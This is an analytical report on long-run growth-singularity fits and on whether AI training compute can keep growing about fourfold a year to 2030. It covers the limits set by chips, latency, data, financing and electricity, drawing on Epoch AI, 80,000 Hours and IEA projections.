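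Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study sudden breakdowns such as market crashes and material failure, had already tested how tightly population data constrain the date. Their curve had the same form as the 2025 fit to METR's time horizons, with population proportional to 1/(t_s − t)^q, where t_s is the date. The 1960 law has q = 1, and as in the METR fit, a larger q goes with a later date. They fitted curves to world population with t_s set in advance to 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three captured the recent acceleration, but later dates fit the recent data better and the early data worse.

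For a world stock-market index, Johansen and Sornette preset dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so moving the date by twenty years required only a modest change in the shape of the curve. (Yakovenko mistakenly quotes these exponents as results for population with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050.) When Johansen and Sornette fitted both the date and the exponent to the population data, the date moved to 2078 and the exponent to 1.9.

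They then added waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches. This reduced the typical error to about a quarter, but the formula now had seven adjustable numbers for 18 data points. The new fit put the date at 2056. To test how stable this result was, they repeated the fit without the latest figures, and again with a figure for 1999 added.

| Data up to | Fitted date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
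| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Almost thirty years of new data made the predicted date 28 years later, so the singularity was about as far away in 1999 as it had been in 1970. Fitting a hyperbola to a quantity that has stopped accelerating should produce this pattern, because each new figure that falls below the curve makes the predicted date later. Johansen and Sornette treated the 1970 result as an outlier and settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

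They regarded a finite-time singularity as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, softened by real-world limits, and did not expect an infinite population. The growth rate had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date, which they interpreted as evidence that the transition had already begun. On this reading, both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support the date, so the date is very hard to test.

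Johansen and Sornette also thought it remarkable that world output and share prices pointed to roughly the same time as population. For output, some of that agreement came from how the economist Brad De Long had made the historical estimates they used. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long filled a gap in the output record using a relation between population growth and output per person that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. For the centuries he reconstructed this way, the output series is partly derived from the population series.

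### World output and the year 2047

In 2020 David Roodman published an analysis of world output for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He preferred output to population because he considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His inflation-adjusted series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Output can accelerate even when families have fewer children, because people also invest in machines, skills and research. Roodman gives a simple example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. All four inputs and output start at 1. Over one generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. This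 triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36. The acceleration would not occur if technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of investment, as in older economic models.

Roodman then built a model in which growth tends to rise with output but random events such as plagues and wars disturb it. In simulations starting in 2019, the median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. When he started the same model in 10,000 BC, the median was 1527. One of the twenty sample histories he plotted reached infinity before 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000. The narrow range around 2047 therefore comes from starting close to the singularity, and it holds only if the law still applies.

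Roodman also tested the model by fitting it, for each date in the record, to earlier data only and checking where the real figure fell among the simulated ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of simulations, which suggests that industrialisation broke with the earlier pattern. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations, meaning that growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted. A simpler version of the model, without random events, projects output of $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that from the 2019 level would require growth of about 11% a year, whereas output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by less than 4% a year.

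Roodman did not present 2047 as a prediction. He noted that innovations take time to spread, and that this delay alone prevents infinite output, although growth could still be enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. He concluded that accelerating growth is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide.

### Growth as a series of exponential phases

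The economist Robin Hanson described the same long record without a singularity. According to Johansen and Sornette, he found that world output looks like the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Over a long timescale, such a sequence resembles a hyperbola. Hanson also obtained a reasonably straight line, with wiggles at the transitions between phases, when he plotted output against the time remaining until 2050.

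The errors in Roodman's model favour Hanson's account. If industry began a new exponential phase, output should first run ahead of a smooth hyperbola and later fall behind it as the growth rate stops rising. Roodman found that output ran ahead in the nineteenth century and has fallen behind since 1990.

An exponential curve doesn't show when the next phase of growth will begin, or whether there will be one. The record contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which is too few to time a third. If a new phase were a hundred times faster than the present one, the world economy would double in about ten weeks. A forecaster who expects such a phase around 2030 needs a reason other than the shape of past growth, such as evidence about AI.

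### Counting milestones

The physicist Alexander Panov and the economic historian Graeme Snooks each described a series of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, with gaps that shrink by a roughly constant factor. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fitted hyperbolas to lists like these and found that the curves converged between 2027 and 2029, close to the date predicted in 1960.

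However, such a list must converge soon after its last entry. If each gap is a third as long as the one before, all the remaining gaps add up to half of the latest one, so a list whose last two milestones fell in 1945 and 1995 would converge in 2020. People who compile these lists usually include something from their own lifetime, so the convergence date tends to fall within a few decades of when they are writing.

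Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who compiled a widely used list of milestones, objected that choosing them is subjective. There is no common measure for comparing the importance of the first cells with that of the internet, and recent events are easier to remember and to divide into separate steps. A list can therefore show acceleration partly because of how its author chose the entries. Modis also argued that the pace of change follows a logistic curve, in which case the milestones would start to spread out again.

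Johansen and Sornette describe a list of economic crises used by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou. Its 14 dates run from 6500 BC in the Neolithic to 1975 in the United States, and the three found that they converged in 2080, give or take 30 years. The list has one entry for the Neolithic but four for Great Britain between 1775 and 1935. In their pattern, the time left until the singularity shrinks by a factor of 1.32 from one crisis to the next. If the end point is 2080, getting from 6500 BC to 1975 takes about 16 steps, but 14 dates provide only 13. The pattern therefore seems to require about three crises that are not on the list.

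## Computing power: what must hold for growth to last until 2030

Most of the evidence that a new phase of growth could begin around 2030 comes from AI, where the growth of training compute is one of the longest-running trends. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That rate is the product of several slower growth rates, each of which depends on something different.

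### What fourfold growth consists of

80,000 Hours breaks the growth in computing power into three factors. Each year, companies spend 2.5 times as much on training, chips become 1.3 times as powerful, and better adaptation of the chips to AI adds another factor of 1.3. Together, these multiply computing power by about 4.2 a year.

Spending on AI chips doubles each year. Spending on training has grown faster, by a factor of about 1.25, because companies are devoting a growing share of their chips to training runs.

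| Component | Yearly factor | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on AI chips | 2 | Revenue and investors' confidence |
| Share of chips used for training runs | 1.25 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Processing power of chips | 1.3 | Physics, though probably not before 2030 |
| Adaptation of chips to AI | 1.3 | Few simplifications remain |

Much of the adaptation is calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Researchers have trained models with 4-bit numbers, but engineers cannot keep halving the length for long.

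Training runs have also become longer, by about 20% a year since 2010. This is part of the spending factor, because using the same chips for longer costs more. Without longer runs, computing power per training run would have grown about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. In 2025, Epoch AI gave tentative evidence that runs were ceasing to lengthen, with the largest settling at around two months. A company that trains a model for too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

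### Epoch AI's 2024 study: four ceilings

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI examined whether fourfold annual growth could last until 2030. It estimated the largest possible training run under each of four limits: electricity, chip production, training data and latency (the delays between calculations that have to happen in order). Epoch gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values and simulated many combinations. It linked quantities that would probably move together, such as chip production and the electricity supply of data centres. It then took the lowest of the four maximums.

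Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of fourfold a year would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹ in six years. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips, and the estimate for data was the least certain.

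The ranges for electricity, chips and data all started below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the study left a real chance that growth would fall short. It assessed only technical feasibility. Epoch thought it plausible that companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, but did not try to settle whether they would.

### The chip ceiling

Epoch measured the supply of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. Training typically uses about 40% of a chip's top speed, so 16 million H100s would perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations in six months. If one company could obtain about a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to provide close to 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Forecast shipments for 2024 were at most 2 million H100s.

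According to Epoch, the bottlenecks in chip production were fast memory and packaging, the step in which TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the leading AI chips, joins processors and memory into a finished unit. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch did not expect a shortage of the silicon wafers from which chips are cut. The H100 chips made in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's relevant production capacity. Epoch projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be about 44% faster than the previous year's.

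Because chips last for several years, Epoch added up the output of successive years to get the world's total stock. It estimated that one company might hold 10% to 40% of the stock and use about 80% of its share for training and the rest to answer users' requests. For a training run of two to nine months, the central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

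The 80% figure assumes that a company divides its chips equally between training and running models in 2029, then has four times as much compute for training in 2030. Running the 2029 models would take a fifth of the 2030 total, leaving 80% for training. But Epoch found in its 2025 report that developers had been using 60% to 80% of their compute to run models. If only 20% to 40% goes to training, the central ceiling falls to between 2.3 and 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still above the target but leaves much less room, unless companies move chips from other work for the few months of a large run.

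### The latency ceiling

Even unlimited chips could not make a training run arbitrarily large, because some calculations have to wait for others. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Chips can work on all the data in a batch at once, but they must finish one batch before starting the next. Within a batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Bigger batches reduce the waiting, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them adds little to what the model learns.

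Epoch calculated the resulting limit from the delay in a single layer. Each layer involves eight large multiplications, four in each direction. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for sharing the results between chips. Each batch therefore takes about 110 microseconds per layer, and Epoch used 120.

By Epoch's formula, a model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take about 0.11 seconds. A common rule for efficient training is to use 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, which comes to 14 quadrillion tokens for this model. With 60 million tokens per batch, a size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have used, there would be 233 million batches. Processing them one after another would take roughly nine months, the longest run that Epoch considered. Training takes about six operations per parameter per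 token, so the total would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Larger clusters have longer delays because results must also travel between servers. Epoch estimated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer for a cluster of 300 million H100s, which lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After accounting for larger models' ability to use larger batches, it put the ceiling between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would reach the bottom of that range about two years after passing 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Latency is therefore unlikely to stop the trend before 2030, and engineers could postpone the limit by connecting chips more directly or building models with fewer layers.

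### The 2025 forecast

In its 2025 report, Epoch used a simpler method. It extended each trend to 2030 unless there was a clear reason for the trend to stop, and it found no such reason. The largest models of 2030 would then use about a thousand times as much training compute as those of 2025. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to train one of these models.

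A cluster large enough to train one of these models would cost about $200 billion, the same estimate as in the 2024 study and close to 1% of the yearly output of the United States. Epoch thought companies could justify the expense, because the revenue of the leading AI developers was growing about threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Companies' existing plans were large enough to keep the trend going until 2028. Epoch considered a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

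### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its current data, gives four measures of how fast compute was growing in 2026.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 8 months |
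| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |

Chip sales are roughly in line with the 2024 study. Its assumptions about the number and speed of new chips imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate has been about 2.5-fold since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

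By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2024 study's central estimate was that the largest run could use about 26% of the world's stock. At that share, a run using 100 million H100-equivalents would require a stock of about 385 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that level in early 2029.

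Individual data centres have grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Since August 2024, the record has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI lists a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and one with 760,000 in May 2026. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at a single site by January 2028. Under the assumptions of the 2024 study, that site could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, about a quarter of the 2030 target of 2 × 10²⁹. If training runs stay at two months, reaching the target would take about 13 such sites working together.

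Spending figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this money pays for running models as well as training them, and some of the increase bought no extra compute because the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

None of these measures directly shows whether the largest training runs are still growing fourfold a year, and Epoch has little data on this for the leading companies' models since early 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that growth has slowed somewhat in pretraining, the first stage, where a language model learns to predict text. Companies have moved compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning grew quickly from a tiny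 share of training compute in 2024 to more than half, so its compute can now grow only about as fast as the total.

### Why training runs cannot outgrow chip supply for long

Training compute has grown fourfold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown only 2.5-fold. Both trends can continue for a while because a single run uses a small share of the world's chips, which Epoch put at about 2.5% in 2025. If runs grow fourfold a year and the stock of chips 2.5-fold, that share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 26% after five years, which happens to be the 2024 study's central estimate of the most that one run could get. At the growth rates in the 2025 report, about 4.5-fold for runs and 2.3-fold for the stock, the share would reach 26% by early 2029. After that, runs could grow only about as fast as the stock, unless one company took over most of the world's chips.

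The same arithmetic applies to everything the leading companies do with compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that their share was 20% and that their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. They would then hold 40% of the world's AI compute after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

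Once the share can't rise any further, the whole industry would have to grow faster to keep up fourfold growth. Epoch calculated that investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Investment could be about $1 trillion in 2027, and doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's present yearly output. Epoch considered such growth feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

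### The limit from lithography machines

Money alone may not sustain the growth in computing power, because manufacturers cannot expand chip production at will. In 2024 AI chips took up a small part of TSMC's advanced production, most of which went into mobile phones. Production of AI chips could therefore grow much faster than chip production as a whole by displacing other products. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up about half of the most advanced capacity, so their share can at most double.

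At this rate of growth, that room would run out by roughly the spring of 2028. If better chips account for a factor of 1.3 in the 2.5-fold annual growth of sales, the number of chips almost doubles each year. With total capacity growing by 20% a year, AI would go from using half of advanced production to using all of it in about a year and a half. Phone makers and other customers would presumably keep some capacity, so the limit would come sooner.

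TSMC would then need new factories, and these need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks it possible that ASML, even at full capacity, could supply only enough machines for 20% more chips a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow about 1.5-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3). The 20% figure comes from remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel and agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. It is a judgement about future capacity rather than a measured trend, but in its 2024 study Epoch also expected advanced wafer production to grow by only 5% to 20% a year.

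Growth in computing power would slow gradually, because existing chips would keep working. If chip sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then began growing 1.5-fold, the total stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Over those two years it would rise 3.3-fold instead of 6.3-fold.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could therefore still be possible by 2030 even if growth slowed from 2029. The slowdown would affect later growth much more, because each further tenfold rise would take more than three times as long. 80,000 Hours notes that the limit might be overcome if AI earned trillions of dollars a year, because TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years. But the revenue would have to come early enough for suppliers to build the extra machines and factories.

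### Whether investors will keep paying

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, and that even this would not meet the demand for compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

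Anthropic's expansion shows how an AI company can borrow far more than it earns. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google made a similar promise about the rent.

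Investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's protection, but they demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The rate is higher partly because the unprotected lenders are repaid last. Epoch concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the leading companies' compute.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

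The fall weakens Epoch's conclusion, which assumed that the market would keep growing, though it does not show that lending has stopped. The loan guarantees also offer less protection in a general downturn, because Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom as the companies they support. The effect on compute would take time to appear. Anthropic's lenders are releasing the money for its chips in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. A lasting loss of confidence would therefore harm projects already under way less than the much larger clusters needed for 2029 and 2030, most of which still need funding.

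## Training data and electricity: whether supplies last until 2030

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Such a run needs training data and electricity as well as chips and the money to buy them. The web's stock of text and the power supply of data centres both grow far more slowly than training compute.

### How long the text will last

In August 2024, the largest known training datasets held about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the pages that search engines cover, held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. The study's summary gives this figure in words, but its calculations treat it as tokens. The total could be as low as 100 trillion counting only text already compiled into datasets, or as high as 3,000 trillion counting private data. Epoch expected the amount of text on the web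 to grow by only about 50% by 2030.

How long this lasts depends on how much data a given amount of compute requires. At 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, a dataset of D tokens suits a model with D/20 parameters, and the compute needed is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

This gives 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 500 trillion tokens, close to Epoch's figure of 8 × 10²⁸. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 750 trillion the web would hold in 2030.

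Because compute grows with the square of the data, a fourfold increase in compute each year requires only twice the data. At that rate, datasets would grow from 15 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in about five years. In a 2024 study that drew on earlier work by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, Epoch therefore expected training to hit a "data wall" for text around 2029.

Datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2025 report. At that rate, they would reach 500 trillion tokens in three and a half years, or early 2028. Datasets can outpace the rule because companies may train a model on more text than is ideal for its size. The report put the stock of public human text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and concluded that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

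### Repetition, images and video

A company that runs out of new text can still train a model on the same text several times or add other kinds of data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens, almost as many as the text. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more.

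Epoch estimated that the supply of training data in 2030 will be between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens, after allowing for repetition and for data too poor to use. It found this range with a simulation and also gave an example of how the supply could reach the upper end.

| Step | Tokens (quadrillions) |
|---|---|
| High estimate of text on the indexed web | 2 |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each | 6 |
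| The stock doubles by 2030 | 12 |
| Filtering for quality removes 80% | 2.4 |
| The model goes through the rest ten times | 24, or roughly 20 |

The range corresponds to training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, or from less than a third of the 2030 target to a thousand times the target. Because compute grows with the square of the amount of data, a fiftyfold uncertainty about data becomes a more than 3,000-fold uncertainty about compute.

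How long training data lasts depends heavily on whether a model learns as much from an image as from the same number of text tokens. Epoch found too little research to know whether learning from images improves a model's use of language. It noted in its 2025 report that models still did worse than people on questions about images, even though the image questions were simpler than those in text-only tests.

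Copyright could also limit the supply, though Epoch expected it to affect quality more than quantity. Individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a company had used their work, but newspapers can sue or charge for a licence. OpenAI has signed agreements with several publishers, including Time and The Atlantic. The best-edited text will therefore probably become more expensive first.

### Training data that models produce themselves

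Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more than half of training compute, needs much less human text. 80,000 Hours describes how a company can give a model 100,000 mathematical problems, keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. The next model can solve harder problems, whose solutions provide more training data. The company checks solutions against something outside the model, such as a known answer or a test that a program must pass, so the process isn't circular. The solutions also contain every step of the reasoning, while web pages often leave some out.

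Reasoning training can generate a large amount of data from a small amount of human data. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started with tens of millions of human tokens and generated trillions more.

Generating training data takes compute, and Epoch AI made a simple calculation of how much. When an AI model reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and its answers become about as good as those of a model with ten times the training compute. A company could therefore use these answers to train that larger model. Generating them would take about as much compute as the training, so the total would double. If the compute available for training grows fourfold a year, that means a delay of six months. Epoch called this very speculative because nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the largest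 scale.

Progress in mathematics in 2026 suggests that a shortage of human text has not held AI back where computers can check the answers. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, models had reached the top of the benchmark's scale. The evidence is indirect, since larger models and longer thinking times also raised the scores.

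The method works less well when results can't be checked quickly and clearly. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and an essay has no correct answer to check against. An AI model can judge the work instead, since judging is often easier than producing. But if the judge makes mistakes, the quality of the data may stop improving however much compute the company uses. Models trained too heavily on their own output can also stagnate or get worse, which is known as model collapse. Epoch AI adds that a language model alone may only be able to generate data resembling what it has already learned. Important abilities might lie outside that range.

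80,000 Hours reported in October 2026 that AI was still worse at messy tasks without clear criteria for success, and at tasks that require a lot of context. However, METR found that AI was improving at a similar rate on the messier tasks in its collection. Training on checkable problems also seems to carry over to other work. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI did not appear to have trained it for that. So there is no clear sign that AI improves more slowly on messy work. Some jobs may still require years of data from real workplaces, and a company cannot shorten that wait by buying more chips.

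A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop training compute from growing before 2030. If half of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 580 trillion tokens, which is less than the web should hold by then. Filtering could remove 85% of the web's text, as it did for the FineWeb dataset, but the company could compensate by training on the remainder about five times. The main effect of the shortage is that obtaining enough data takes more compute and more money for licence fees. The shortage could also slow progress on work that nobody can quickly check, even while training compute keeps growing.

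### Why a training run might need 6 gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. To estimate how many gigawatts a 2030 training run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).

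A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

- Chips would do four times as many calculations per unit of energy, because their efficiency had improved about 1.28-fold a year since 2010.
- Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the efficiency again.
- Training runs would last three times as long, so that each chip could do more of the work.

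Together these changes give a factor of 24. The power needed is then

27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

or about 6 GW.

The third change only spreads the same energy use over more time. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, and the 2030 run would have to last three times as long, or about seven months. If runs instead stay about as long as Llama's, as Epoch's later evidence suggests, the factor falls from 24 to 8 and the power needed rises to 17 GW.

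Epoch AI's 2025 forecasts of the power needed for the largest AI training runs or clusters in 2030 range from 6 to 17 GW. Epoch AI projected about 10 GW by 2030 because the largest training runs already needed more than 100 MW, and that figure had grown 2.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* started from xAI's Colossus cluster, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and extended a similar trend to project 9 GW for the leading cluster in June 2030.

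No industrial site uses that much electricity. Large aluminium smelters need about 1 GW, and the largest power station in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, can produce 6.8 GW. In 2024 Epoch AI expected individual AI sites to draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030. A training run that needed more power would have to use several sites, each processing part of every batch of data and then exchanging results with the others.

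Distance would not rule out spreading a training run across several sites. Epoch considered sites joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where signal travel would add about 0.11 seconds per batch. The sites could still process 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run far larger than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They would need faster connections than a single 2024 network switch could provide, but Epoch thought these would be easier to arrange than the power.

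Epoch estimated that American data centres would have about 30 GW for AI by 2030, and that one company could use 26% of it, or 8 GW, for a single training run. The full range was 2 to 45 GW. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI sites around the world. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. If one company could use 26% of that, it would have 13 GW.

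### Projections for 2030

Electricity forecasts are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), and a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 TWh. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that electricity use by the world's data centres would roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's yearly outlook in November raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh. A 6 GW cluster running all year would use 53 TWh, about 5% of the revised total.

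Two American projections also appeared in 2026. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from the Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates future consumption from planned shipments of chips and other equipment. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the electricity research institute EPRI, uses data on existing, unfinished and planned sites. Its projections are about 60% higher than those EPRI made in 2024.

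| Projection for 2030 | Area | Data centres' use | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April | World | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| IEA, November, as reported by Asianet Newsable | World | 1,000 TWh | Not given |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | United States | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) |
| Blanford and colleagues | United States | 380 to 790 TWh | 9% to 17% |

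The IEA's and the Berkeley laboratory's central figures are hard to reconcile. Blanford and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, so the laboratory's 649 TWh would mean an increase of around 460 TWh. That is about as much growth as the IEA expects worldwide from 2025 to 2030, so both could be right only if data centres' electricity use elsewhere hardly grew.

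Part of the difference probably comes from how each projection treats delays. The IEA lowered its outlook to account for shortages of power equipment and chips. EPRI's range depends on how many projects developers finish. Its low case, 9% of American electricity, assumes that most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). The medium case, 13%, assumes that all the sites under construction are running, along with three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.

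The IEA's projection implies that growth in AI's computing power will slow markedly. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year, compared with 50% in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. If the whole industry keeps improving at that rate, AI's total computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.34), well below the 2.3-fold that Epoch expected in its 2025 report. Over five years, computing power would rise 13-fold instead of 64-fold. A wider switch to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers would narrow the gap.

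### How long new power takes

Whether the power arrives by 2030 depends on equipment and permissions that take years to obtain. The two figures for 2026 in the table come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's April report, and the rest come from Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| What a data centre may need | Typical time | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | 2024 |
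| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | 2026 |
| Connection of a new power plant to the American grid | 5 years on average | 2024 |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | 2026 |
| Construction of a power station above 3 GW | About 5 years | 2024 |
| Transmission lines | About 10 years | 2024 |

A company that orders a gas turbine in December 2026 can expect it around the end of 2031. Most of the turbines that will power data centres in 2030 must therefore already be on order. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are expanding existing factories only modestly and building few new ones. In 2024, Epoch thought companies could arrange a rapid expansion of gas power within three to five years, but the shortage makes that look optimistic.

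Solar plants avoid the wait for turbines, but they usually need a grid connection and produce nothing at night, when data centres still need power. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the IEA's estimate that renewable plants take one to five years to complete, while transmission projects can take three to five times longer. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than local grids can now supply at their peak.

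Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building gas plants next to their data centres. The IEA expects such plants to provide 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. They need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid to draw on when a generator fails or demand swings. A 6 GW cluster would require 8 to 10 GW of generators. Developers have proposed 70 GW of onsite power, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

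80,000 Hours estimates that if AI chip sales stayed at their present level, AI chips would use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028. A further tenfold rise by 2030 would bring that to 40% or more. More efficient chips would lower that share, since at recent rates of improvement ten times the computing power would need about six times the electricity. But that would still be roughly 24% of the American supply, well above the highest projection for all data centres.

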